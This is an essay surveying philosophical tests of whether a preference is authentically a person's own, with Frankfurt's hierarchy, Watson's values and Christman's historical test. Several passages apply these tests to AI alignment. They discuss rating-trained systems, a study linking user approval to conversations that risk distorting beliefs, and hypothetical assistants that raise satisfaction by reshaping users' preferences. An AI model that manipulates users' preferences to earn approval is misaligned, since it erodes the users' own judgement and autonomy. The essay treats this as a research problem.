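# When a preference is authentically one's own: hierarchical, procedural and substantive criteria compared

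## Preferences, authority and the kinds of test that have been proposed

An autonomous person governs herself by acting on motives, reasons and values of her own. Yet much of what anyone wants comes from parents, religion, advertising, a persuasive friend or habit. A preference, broadly, is a lasting disposition to want or choose one thing over another. An outside source alone cannot stop a preference from being a person's own, or nobody would have any preferences of their own. But some sources do seem to disqualify a preference. Brainwashing and addiction are the stock examples, though philosophers agree little on what exactly goes wrong in them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Personal Autonomy*, 2002). Since the 1970s they have proposed rival tests of when a preference is a person's own.

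The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* returns throughout to a case that Paul Benson described in 1991. An eighteen-year-old student does well at college, has many friends and leads a busy life. She also regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends many hours and much of her money on her hair, make-up and body shape. She would say that she wants to look this way, but a friend may doubt that the want is her own. On the friend's view, she has absorbed the fashion industry's rule that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and she would not want the treatments without that rule.

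Uma Narayan, a philosopher who wants to keep the state out of people's voluntary choices, holds that a normal adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious impairment and nobody literally coerces her. By this standard the student chooses autonomously, since nobody forces her and she is not ill. Most feminist writers on autonomy think these criteria are incomplete, because an upbringing in an unequal society can shape what a person wants without making her ill and without anyone threatening her, but they disagree about what to add.

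### What follows if a preference has authority

The friend's doubt matters because she might act on it. A preference has authority when others ought to respect it because it is the person's own, even if they think it foolish. If the student's wish has authority, her friend may argue with her but may not hide her credit card.

In a minimal sense, everyone has authority over herself. Nobody else can make up a person's mind for her, and if she decides to do whatever a friend advises, that decision is still her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy compares a person to a political leader, who may hold office and still lack real power to govern. The proposed tests are meant to identify the cases in which a person has real power over herself as well as this minimal authority.

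Paternalism is interference with someone's actions or knowledge, against her will, for her own good. The usual objection is that it treats her as unable to judge her own good, and this objection is strongest when she is able to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, who began the modern debate, wanted a way to distinguish the decisions that deserve protection. A choice rooted in the person's own values and commitments deserves protection, but a lapse against her better judgement may not.

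Medicine has built the same idea into its rules. The Belmont Report of 1979, which sets American guidelines for experiments on human subjects, requires researchers to treat participants as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished, chiefly through informed consent. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in their standard bioethics textbook, accept that a patient can autonomously let religious or community norms guide her. A patient who refuses food and may be anorexic is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports that some bioethicists think an aversion to eating may by its nature count against her competence, while others resist judging competence by what a patient wants.

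Developers of AI systems now face a version of the question. A common method is to collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to reward the first model in further training. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "preferentist" for the wider outlook that takes preferences to represent a person's values adequately and aims to satisfy them. Training on ratings serves people well only if they would stand by what they approve of.

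Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that an exchange could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual. The researchers suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. If the second explanation is right, a developer still has to ask whether that desire has authority.

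*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. It is already unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well, Alice ends up content in a state that would have horrified her at the start.

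A fuller record of her preferences does not settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues construct a second case, in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would never want to see conspiracy material now, but would always want it once converted. The same influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics does not, so the model alone cannot determine which Bob's preferences should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes "legitimate" changes of moral preference, which an AI system should take into account, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Drawing that line requires the kind of test the student's friend needs.

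### Good for her, rational, or hers

The friend could be making any of three complaints about the beauty treatments: that they are bad for the student, that it is irrational to want them, or that the desire for them is not really her own. People easily move from one complaint to another.

If the treatments leave her poorer and no happier, that bears on whether the preference is good for her, but it does not show that the preference is not her own, since people knowingly want things that are bad for them. Conversely, if a hypnotist planted in a smoker a lasting wish to give up cigarettes, the wish would do the smoker good, but one could still ask whether it was the smoker's own.

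Rationality has a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, which comes from the theory of rational choice used by economists and many AI researchers, a person is rational if her preferences are consistent enough for a single scale of utility to represent them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that this theory does not address which preferences are acceptable. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a ranking of A over B over C also leaves out why anyone holds it. The student's choices could form a perfectly consistent ranking whether she adopted her standard of beauty after long thought or absorbed it at twelve. In the broad sense, a person is rational if she responds to the reasons there are, but what is rational for her can still seem to differ from what is her own. Philosophers discuss a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption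 but cannot recognise herself in doing so. Some hold that if she keeps the child, she acts against her own judgement but not against anything very deep in herself.

The remaining question is whose preference it is. Calling it "hers" can refer to authenticity, which is the fit between a preference and who the person is, or to autonomy, which is her governing herself through her own working capacities. One can be present without the other. Whether the friend could ever find out the answer is a separate question.

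These questions are distinct, but their answers may be related. Susan Wolf holds that a person is not free in the relevant sense unless she can tell right from wrong. Such a link needs an argument, and it is easy to assume the link by accident. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) contrasts the satisfaction of an induced preference with the flourishing that goes with an "informed, reflectively endorsed, and revisable commitment". The contrast is plausible, but its standard combines what is good for the person, how well she has reasoned and whether she endorses the result, so a preference that falls short could have failed in any of these ways.

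### How the tests differ from one another

Two people could have the same desires, the same opinions about those desires and the same calm when they think them over, even if one reached this state through ordinary life and a hypnotist put the other into it overnight. On Frankfurt's test only the present structure of the mind matters, so both pass or both fail. (His subject was freedom of the will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain that others later adopted his account as a model of autonomy.) John Christman's test depends on how the person came by the desire and how she would regard that process, so it can treat the two differently. History also matters for what Jon Elster calls adaptive preferences. In his example, a fox stops wanting grapes once he sees that he cannot reach them, and his indifference is suspect only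 because of how he arrived at it.

Tests also divide into procedural and substantive ones. A preference passes a procedural test if it survives, or would survive, the right kind of reflection, whether it is a wish to run a company or to enter a convent. Such a test is content-neutral, while a substantive test has values built into it. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, contrasts an approach on which any values will do if one accepts them on one's own with an approach on which a person must be able to revise her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

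Substantive tests can be strong or weak. A strong test rules out certain preferences because of their content, so a wish to be a slave could not be autonomous however carefully the person had considered it. A weak test rules out no particular preference but requires the person to meet some standard in her attitude to herself. Carolyn McLeod requires justified trust in one's own competence and moral integrity, while Benson requires a sense of being worthy to answer for what one does. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (2024) describes the difference as one between direct limits on content and content that enters indirectly.

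Some theories are hard to classify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Wolf's view as strongly substantive, because the ability to identify right and wrong is a demanding requirement with moral content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives does not, following Benson's reasoning that the requirement doesn't by itself rule out any preference, since someone able to judge well may still judge badly. Diana Meyers holds that autonomy consists in exercising the skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction, and she presents this theory as neutral about content. But she also thinks that a person without self-respect may never acquire those skills, which arguably makes the theory weakly substantive.

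Philosophers also differ over whether they are assessing local autonomy, which concerns a single preference or choice, or global autonomy, which concerns a person's life as a whole. An addicted smoker may run her life well overall and still be unable to control her smoking. Marina Oshana reserves the word "autonomy" for a lasting condition in which someone has real power over the matters that shape her life. On her view, a feudal serf lacks autonomy however content he is with his lord's protection. Meyers distinguishes between control over particular decisions and control over the larger ones within a life. A girl raised to see marriage and motherhood as her only serious options may become very skilled at particular decisions and still have little say over the large ones.

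Autonomy may also be a matter of degree, while many practices that rely on it need a yes or a no, such as deciding whether a patient's consent is valid. One solution is to set a threshold. Marilyn Friedman holds that a woman who takes on a subservient role out of her deepest commitments passes it, though she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral and political philosophy similarly distinguishes basic autonomy, which most adults must have if the concept is to support equal standing, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. A threshold gives everyone above it the same protection from paternalism, instead of reducing that protection as people's abilities decline. The student's friend could then know that outside pressure had narrowed the student's choices and still owe her the respect due to an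 adult who can think about her options. The difficulty is showing that the threshold is not arbitrary.

### Why content-neutrality attracts, and what it costs

The main attraction of a content-neutral test is that it separates self-rule from right-rule, or governing oneself correctly. Autonomy protects people from interference, and it would protect them very little if every sufficiently bad choice counted as not really theirs. Under a neutral test, a preference for dependence and family ties can be as autonomous as one for self-reliance, and a person can autonomously embrace an inherited faith or reject it. Narayan objects to treating women like those of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India as dupes. These women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that this restricts their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and social standing that go with it.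 A neutral notion of autonomy also has a political advantage, because citizens who disagree about the good life can share it more readily than one that presupposes a particular answer.

The student's case shows a drawback of neutral tests. She has internalized the link between looks and worth so deeply that she may endorse it each time she reflects. Benson doubts that she would have resisted the norm even if she had watched herself acquire it. A neutral test then counts the preference as hers, and the friend must either drop the suspicion or support it by finding some defect in the student's reflection. If autonomy is only the ability to choose, whatever one chooses, it is also unclear why others should defer to it when someone uses it for worthless or depraved ends. The neutralist can answer that the ability to decide has value in itself, whatever the decision.

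If the concept of autonomy is not neutral, it may cover only the ways of life that a particular theorist finds acceptable. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) adds a political objection to theories that make good social conditions part of what autonomy is. It argues that when autonomy is used to limit paternalism, these theories have the perverse implication that oppressed people stand to lose that protection because they are oppressed. Some philosophers look for a middle course in weak requirements that reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept.

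Most proposals belong to one of five families, though many philosophers combine them. The table lists prominent defenders, including Agnieszka Jaworska on caring, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on responsiveness to reasons, and Andrea Westlund on answerability.

| Family of test | The question to ask about the preference | Defenders | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order endorsement | Does she want, at a higher level, to be moved by it? | Frankfurt, Dworkin | Procedural; present structure |
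| Acceptance on reflection | Would she accept it, without feeling alienated from it, if she considered how she came to have it? | Christman | Procedural; history |
| Responsiveness to reasons and skills of self-government | Can she recognise reasons for and against it and change with them, and has she the skills to find out and direct what she wants? | Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza, Meyers | Capacities; neutral or weakly substantive, depending on the version |
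| Caring | Does it belong to a stable pattern of emotions and desires centred on something that matters to her? | Frankfurt in other essays, Jaworska | Content-neutral; present structure, over time |
| Further requirements | Does she respect and trust herself, stand ready to answer for it, and have real power over her own life? | Benson, McLeod, Westlund, Oshana | Mostly weakly substantive; Westlund calls hers neutral, and Oshana adds social conditions |

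## Endorsement by higher-order desires

Most later tests of whether a preference is a person's own either build on Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* or react against it. Frankfurt began by observing that people, apparently unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker craves a cigarette and would rather not crave it. Watson (1982) reprinted the essay in *Free Will*, with an introduction that raises some of the main objections to it.

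### First-order desires, the will and second-order volitions

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A person has many at once, and some conflict. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean the first-order desire that moves a person to act, or would move her if she acted. Her will can differ from what she intends, because a stronger desire may override a settled intention when it is time to act.

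A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt describes a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug but does not want the craving to make him take it, and he may prudently arrange things so that he can't. His second-order desire therefore has no bearing on what he wants his will to be.

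Unlike the physician, most people who wish their desires were different want the new desire to move them to act. Someone who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire be his will. Frankfurt treats the capacity for such volitions as the mark of a person. He calls creatures that lack them wantons, and he includes all non-human animals, very young children and perhaps some adults. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires wins. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that an adult without such volitions would surely still be a person, and Frankfurt admits that his use of the word "person" is somewhat arbitrary.

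Frankfurt holds that when someone's desires conflict and she forms a second-order volition in favour of one of them, she makes that desire more truly her own and withdraws herself from the other. He calls this identification.

### The three addicts

Frankfurt illustrates the claim with three drug addicts who have the same physical condition and the same irresistible craving. One of them, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. Both his craving and his desire to abstain are his in a literal sense, but he has sided with the desire to abstain. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, and on Frankfurt's test the craving is not truly his.

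The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but it never occurs to him to ask whether he wants to act on the craving. Since he takes no side, the test gives no reason to call either desire more his own.

The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to renew it. Frankfurt says the addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But it also moves him because he wants it to, so he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. On Frankfurt's test the craving is his own, even though he could not have resisted it.

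These verdicts affect what other people may do. If a preference deserves respect because the person endorses it, friends who lock away the unwilling addict's drugs are acting on the preference he endorses, while friends who do the same to the willing addict are overriding his. Many people would accept the first conclusion but hesitate over the second, since the willing addict may be ruining his life just as fast.

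The test is also easy to pass. A volition need not come from deliberate reflection, since some people are kind whenever they want to be, without forethought or struggle. Frankfurt does not restrict the grounds for forming a volition, and he allows that a person may form one capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. The student who spends her money on beauty treatments passes as long as she wants to be moved by her wish for the right look.

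In the 1970s Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view with a second condition, analysing autonomy as authenticity plus what he called procedural independence. Authenticity, for him, meant identifying with the motives on which one acts. Procedural independence meant coming to identify with them without influences that subvert one's powers of reflection, such as deception, manipulation or hypnotic suggestion. It does not require thinking differently from everyone else. A woman who decides, after thinking freely, to follow her church in everything still has procedural independence.

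In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin dropped his earlier requirement of identification and defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order ones. This avoids the awkward result that the unwilling addict could gain autonomy by ceasing to mind his addiction, as he could if autonomy were simply agreement between first-order and higher-order preferences.

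### Why a higher desire should count for more

*Free Agency* (Watson 1975) makes the most influential objection to Frankfurt, which is that a second-order volition is itself a desire. If someone has two conflicting desires and forms a volition in favour of one, she has added a third desire, and nothing yet explains why it should be more her own than the other two. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict does not care which of his first-order desires wins. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if it had authority over the second-order ones, and that authority would also need explaining.

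Frankfurt anticipated the problem. He wrote that nothing in principle limits the series of higher-order desires, but that a person can end it without cutting it off arbitrarily. When she identifies decisively with a first-order desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the possible higher levels. Someone who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want this does not arise.

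Watson found Frankfurt's reply, that a decisive commitment ends the regress, either lame or self-defeating. If "decisive" means only that the person refuses to consider desires of a higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment gives the desire its special standing, the desire's order does not matter, since a person could commit herself directly to a course of action without any second-order desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, also thinks the reply seems makeshift. He adds that Frankfurt locates freedom in people's power to review their desires, yet stops the regress with a commitment that is no longer open to review.

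Over the next two decades Frankfurt tried to say what makes a commitment decisive. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, he came to describe identification as a matter of decision and compared it to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could keep checking the result, but she may stop because she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, a person may stop questioning her desires because she expects that further reflection would not change her mind.

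Comparing reflection on a desire to checking a sum helps explain why it need not be arbitrary to stop reflecting, but it does less to explain why the resulting verdict has authority. A sum has a correct answer no matter who adds it up, so agreement between checks is evidence that the answer is right. When repeated reflection keeps giving the same verdict on a desire, it shows that the person's attitudes are stable, but whether stable attitudes are authentically her own is the point in dispute.

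Frankfurt then turned to wholeheartedness, the condition of having an undivided will, and finally explained it through satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when she has no interest in changing her attitude to it. Satisfaction is an absence of restlessness and need not involve a further opinion or desire, so it starts no new regress. It is also different from approval, since on his later view someone can accept a desire as her own while thinking it trivial or even bad.

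People can be satisfied, in the sense of being free of restlessness, for bad reasons. Someone who is depressed or exhausted may have stopped wanting to change anything about herself, and it would be strange to conclude that her desires have become more fully hers. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, lists the successive additions to the theory and doubts how far they solve the problem. The regress is at least no longer fatal in its original form, because satisfaction stops it without adding another level of desire. But Frankfurt still has to explain why being settled should confer authority.

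### Ambivalent people

Requiring wholeheartedness also creates a problem when someone is ambivalent. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that an unresolved conflict among someone's second-order desires, if severe enough, destroys him as a person, because either it paralyses him or his will operates without him and he becomes a helpless bystander to the forces that move him. Frankfurt later held that the ambivalent person does not know what he really wants, and on his theory there may be no fact about this to know.

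Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move abroad, away from her ageing father. Part of her wants to act on her ambition, and part wants to act on her loyalty to him. If only wholehearted preferences are a person's own, then neither preference is hers, and nobody could respect her wishes by deferring to either. Yet the decision and her divided loyalties both plainly seem to be hers. She may be torn because she sees accurately that both things matter and that she can't have both.

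Frankfurt's partial answer is that a person can be wholehearted and still have contrary desires. The woman could decide to go, still miss her father, and be wholehearted, provided she no longer wants her wish to stay to move her to act. She may still be in conflict with that wish, but her will is no longer divided. This answer covers many people we would ordinarily call ambivalent, but not someone who acts while still divided about which desire should move them.

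Philosophers disagree about whether that remaining division is a defect. Zillmer (2008), in *The Unity of Identity*, defends unity as an ideal, arguing that conflict within a person's identity undermines her autonomy, integrity and capacity to commit to a romantic partner. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* instead treats wholeheartedness as one model of personal integrity among others and argues that living by it has substantial disadvantages. Both positions can be right about different things. Deep conflict often makes it harder for people to carry out their decisions, but those decisions may still be their own. A better test of ownership seems to be a weaker condition than unity, one that lets a person endorse each of two rival desires.

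There is a further reason for caution about wholeheartedness. Honest reflection can leave people divided, while a thorough enough indoctrination leaves them serene.

### The hypnotist

Frankfurt's test does not consider how a person acquired her desires, so a hypnotist could implant desires that pass it. Suppose he gives a woman a desire to hand over her savings to him and a second-order volition that this desire should move her. He also removes any restlessness that might lead her to reconsider. When she wakes, she gladly hands over the money. She passes every version of the test because she has the will she wants, is wholehearted about it, and is satisfied.

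Watson made essentially this objection in 1982, using as his example the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who might well have effective second-order volitions. He thought the theory handles compulsion well because a compulsive desire typically goes against what the person wants to want. Brainwashing seems to need a different treatment because it can shape the higher-order desires themselves.

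Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He wrote that someone else can, without incoherence, be responsible for a person's having the will she wants. In a footnote he supposed that another man had deliberately addicted the willing addict, and argued that both men may then be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compared them to two people who, unaware of each other, each flick one of two switches, either of which would turn on the same light. Each is fully responsible for the light, though neither is solely responsible.

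A serious argument for this position is that higher-order attitudes have outside sources just as other preferences do, so an outside source alone cannot disqualify them. A stroke or a religious upbringing might produce exactly the state of mind that the hypnotist produced. Anyone who thinks the hypnotised woman fails the test has to say which causes disqualify an attitude and why.

Dworkin's procedural independence is meant to do this, and it gives the intuitive verdict, since the hypnotist bypassed the woman's powers of reflection. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy calls accounts incomplete if they merely stipulate that certain influences interfere with the way people form intentions. Deception and hypnosis seem different from education, but a defender of procedural independence has to explain the difference without simply saying that education leaves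 people autonomous. John Christman's historical test is one attempt to do so.

Frankfurt's footnote is about responsibility, not authority. Someone could hold the woman responsible for what she does after the hypnosis and still deny that anyone has to defer to her wish to give away her savings. The hypnotist in particular seems unable to defend himself by saying that she fully endorses the gift, since he caused her endorsement as well as her wish. An AI system that could shape what its users endorse would be in the same position.

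### Watson's values

In the same 1975 paper, Watson proposed that the important division is between what a person values and what merely moves her, not between levels of desire. To value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, and people sometimes want things they do not think good at all. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither sees any merit in the act, even one outweighed by its drawbacks.

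Watson describes a person's valuational system as the considerations that, together with her beliefs about the facts, lead her to judge what she should do, all things considered. Her motivational system consists of the considerations that actually move her. The two overlap a good deal, since valuing something also means wanting it in the right circumstances. But they can differ, and then her own will prevents her from getting what she most values. On this view, a free agent can act on her values. A kleptomaniac's thefts seem unfree because his desire to steal operates more or less independently of his judgement.

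This theory answers the regress because values do not depend on a higher-order desire for their standing. A person can reject one of her values only from the standpoint of others she keeps, and if she sincerely rejects an end, it is no longer among her values. She cannot step back from all her values at once without losing any standpoint from which to act. Watson also thinks that Frankfurt misdescribes deliberation. In his view, people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to move them, and their second-order volitions follow from the answer.

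Watson's distinction also covers a case that the hierarchy handles badly. An exercise in Pomona College's teaching notes is to think of someone who would be more free if she acted on her first-order desires than on her wishes about them. A person with a puritan upbringing could be an example, if he wishes he had no sexual desires but in his considered judgement sees nothing wrong with them. For Watson, such an inhibition is only a product of acculturation, and wanting something because of acculturation is not the same as valuing it. The friend of the beauty-conscious student could use this distinction to ask whether the student actually thinks looking right is worth the money, or only feels guilty when she neglects it.

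The distinction is less useful when the student does think so. Watson defines values by what a person would say, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, about what makes a life good, and the student may have absorbed that answer along with the rest. He concedes in his 1982 introduction that brainwashing is as much a problem for his own theory as for Frankfurt's. He also treats divided people much as Frankfurt does. He allows for ultimate conflicts and irresolvable tensions, but suspects that someone with two sufficiently separate standpoints has no standpoint at all.

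People also sometimes act against their best judgement without feeling driven by an alien force. A man who stays at a party until four in the morning may think staying is a mistake and still be wholehearted about it. Watson later accepted that a person can freely do what she does not judge best. If he is right, a person's values alone do not determine which desires she identifies with.

Laura Ekstrom's theory, as Whittingham presents it in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, falls between Frankfurt's and Watson's. Ekstrom keeps higher-order desires but counts only those formed in seeking what is good, and she gives authority to the ones that cohere with the rest of the person's character. Her answer to the regress, like Watson's, depends on judgements of value. A person whose whole character came from indoctrination could also meet her conditions.

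### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman looks for a person's standpoint in her plans. He holds that a plan, unlike a mere desire, commits her in advance, shapes her later deliberation and stays in place unless she has reason to reconsider it. Some plans are general policies, including policies about her own motives. A manager may still wish for revenge, for example, but have a policy of not treating that wish as a reason when he decides on promotions.

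Bratman explains the authority of these policies by their role over time. People carry out projects, keep promises and build careers across many years, and their plans connect what they do now with what they did before and will do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, plans help to make an agent more than a mere sequence of mental states. The manager's policy has this authority because it helps to unify his life, and it would do so even if he never formed a desire about the policy, so the regress does not begin. Bratman adds that the person must be satisfied with the policy, meaning roughly that it does not conflict with their other policies about their motives. This is more demanding than the mere lack of restlessness that a depressed person might show.

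Policies can also decide choices that a person's values leave open. Someone may think a life in a religious order and a life with children equally good, or may be unable to compare them. Once she commits to one, that commitment becomes part of who she is. The woman who is thinking of moving abroad can likewise adopt a policy while still feeling both loyalties. Bratman's view therefore accounts for ambivalent people better than a demand for wholeheartedness does, although someone whose policies conflict still has no settled standpoint.

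The appeal to policies does not solve the problem of the hypnotist, who could implant a policy as easily as a desire, and the implanted policy would then organise the woman's life as well as any other. According to the encyclopedia entry, the origin of a higher-order desire, value or plan makes no difference on any view of this kind. A plan may also last longer than the reasons for it. Suppose a man has spent thirty years as a lawyer because his father wished it, and has never reconsidered. The policy is central to his life because he has followed it for so long, but it is not obviously more his own than his neglected wish to paint.

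### Motives that a person repudiates

Whittingham raises a doubt about all these theories, on which a person governs herself when a privileged part of her mind is in control. The unwilling addict finds his dealer, pays him and prepares the dose, which takes considerable intelligent agency. If the craving is outside him, it is hard to explain how these are his actions at all. She proposes instead that autonomy depends on how much of the person's outlook enters into the decision, and that it comes in degrees.

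Frankfurt compared motives that are outside a person to bodily movements that merely happen to him. In a later essay that Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt observes that people attribute to a person, strictly speaking, only some of the events in the history of his body. A muscle spasm happens in him, but he is passive in it. Frankfurt held that certain events in a person's mind are like this too. The parallel is imperfect, since a craving moves someone through his own planning and a spasm does not. It still shows why the unwilling addict's complaint makes sense, because he is reporting that he opposed a desire in himself and it moved him anyway.

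Despite these objections, if a person thinking clearly rejects a motive, it is hard to call the motive hers in any sense that would oblige others to defer to it. There are exceptions, such as when she rejects a harmless desire because her upbringing taught her to be ashamed of it. If the student had told her friend that she hated caring so much about her looks, the friend would have had good reason to help her resist. But endorsing a motive does not show that it is one's own, so her saying that she is happy to care about her looks does not settle whose preference it is.

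## Acceptance of a preference on reflection about its history

The woman torn between a career abroad and her ageing father does not wholeheartedly approve of either motive, but she rejects neither. John Christman builds his test on the difference between approving of a motive and not rejecting it. He holds that a preference is a person's own if she would not be alienated from it when she considered how she came to have it. Because his test takes history into account, it also gives him a way to deal with the hypnotised woman, who passes every version of Frankfurt's test.

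### From approval to the absence of rejection

Every value has some outside source, so Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, asked which personal histories leave a value the person's own. Robert Young had suggested that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning how her upbringing produced it. Christman objected that severe enough conditioning could make her identify with the desire even then. He objected similarly to theories that require only that a person's desires fit together, since brainwashing could produce an entire coherent life.

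Christman's own test, which Mele (1993) quotes in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*, has three conditions. First, the person must have attended to the desire as it developed without resisting it, or be such that she would not have resisted if she had attended. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman sets a low standard of rationality, which requires that her beliefs contain no manifest contradictions and that her preferences not run in a circle, as they would if she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

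The hypnotised woman fails this test because she would have resisted if she had watched the hypnotist at work. But the question about resistance gives odd results in ordinary cases. A child may fight every piano lesson and grow into an adult who loves playing, and that love seems to be her own despite her resistance. A teenager may be delighted to take up smoking and hate the habit at forty, when the craving seems foreign to him even though he never resisted acquiring it.

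In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman accepts that his original formulation was too limited. He now says that what matters is the person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, and that she need not approve of the history itself. Someone may think her upbringing was too restrictive and still accept the person it made her. He also thinks the account should cover more than desires, since people can lack autonomy with respect to their emotions, skills and bodies as well. He first made this concession in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele.

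In the same chapter, Christman explains why he requires the absence of alienation instead of identification. "Identifying" with a trait can mean merely admitting that one has it, as an addict who hates his craving can. It can also mean endorsing the trait wholeheartedly and without regret, which most people can't do for much of their character. Christman thinks that some inner conflict is inevitable and that an ironic acceptance of it may be healthy. His condition is therefore stronger than admission and weaker than full endorsement. It lets the woman with the ageing father count both her ambition and her loyalty as her own.

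### The conditions of 2009

Christman gave the fullest statement of the theory in his book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces its five conditions. They apply to a person's basic organising values and commitments, and together Christman intends them to be generally sufficient for autonomy. In plainer words, they are:

1. The person can form effective intentions on the basis of the value, which takes social, bodily and emotional abilities as well as intellectual ones.
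2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on her other basic motives.
3. The reflection that matters is sustained, covers a variety of conditions, and takes in an adequate account of the historical processes that gave rise to the value.
4. If she reflected in this way, she would not be alienated from the value. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, given the identity that has guided her over time.
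5. No distorting factor constrains the reflection.

Christman calls the requirements about ability and capacity "competence", and the requirements about reflection "authenticity". Competence alone is not enough, because someone might have the capacity to reflect, never use it, and go on acting on traits she would find unacceptable if she did. Using the capacity is not enough either, because an unwilling addict may understand his life perfectly and still be unable to stop. Christman concludes that an autonomous person must be able to change any traits she is alienated from. She need not be able to change the rest, so a believer who is not alienated from her faith can hold it autonomously even if she could not imagine leaving it.

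Christman imagines a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she has suppressed. If she would disavow her politics on learning the cause, they are not autonomously hers. He asks people to reflect on one trait at a time, since nobody can examine her whole character from outside it.

For Christman, alienation involves negative feelings about a trait as well as disapproval of it. The alienated person is only half-heartedly moved by the trait, feels that it constricts her like an external force, and wants to be rid of it. One reason for including emotion is that people can disapprove of a trait without being troubled by it. A man may agree that his devotion to a football club is absurd and go on enjoying every match, and it would be strange to call the devotion foreign to him. Emotion also matters for people who feel trapped whenever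 they act on a certain value but cannot put their objection into words. Christman wants to avoid picturing the autonomous person as a detached thinker who assesses her desires as if they were hypotheses.

It is less clear whether alienation requires both a negative feeling and a negative judgement. The 2009 wording joins the two with "and", while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives takes either to be enough. The man with the puritan upbringing is ashamed of his sexual desires but sees nothing wrong with them. His desires are alien to him if a negative feeling is enough, but remain his if alienation requires both. Requiring both seems better here, but then a woman who calmly judges that an advertiser manipulated her into a taste, and feels no revulsion, would have to count the taste as her own.

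Quante objects that Christman is also unclear about how much alienation disqualifies a trait. If any amount is enough, his test is about as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement he rejected. If the alienation must be so deep that someone cannot present a minimally settled sense of herself to others, the test excludes very little. Most real doubts about whether a preference is one's own fall between these extremes, and Christman offers no criterion for them.

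Quante adds that a person who judges one of her own traits harshly is still exercising autonomy. This seems right about the person, but it doesn't refute Christman's point about the trait. When the unwilling addict condemns his craving, the condemnation expresses his autonomy, and that is why his friends have no obligation to respect the craving.

### Whether the reflection has to happen

For Christman, it is enough that a person would not be alienated from a preference if she reflected on its history, even if she never does. A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this too weak, because it allows a person who has never asked what makes a life good to be fully autonomous. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

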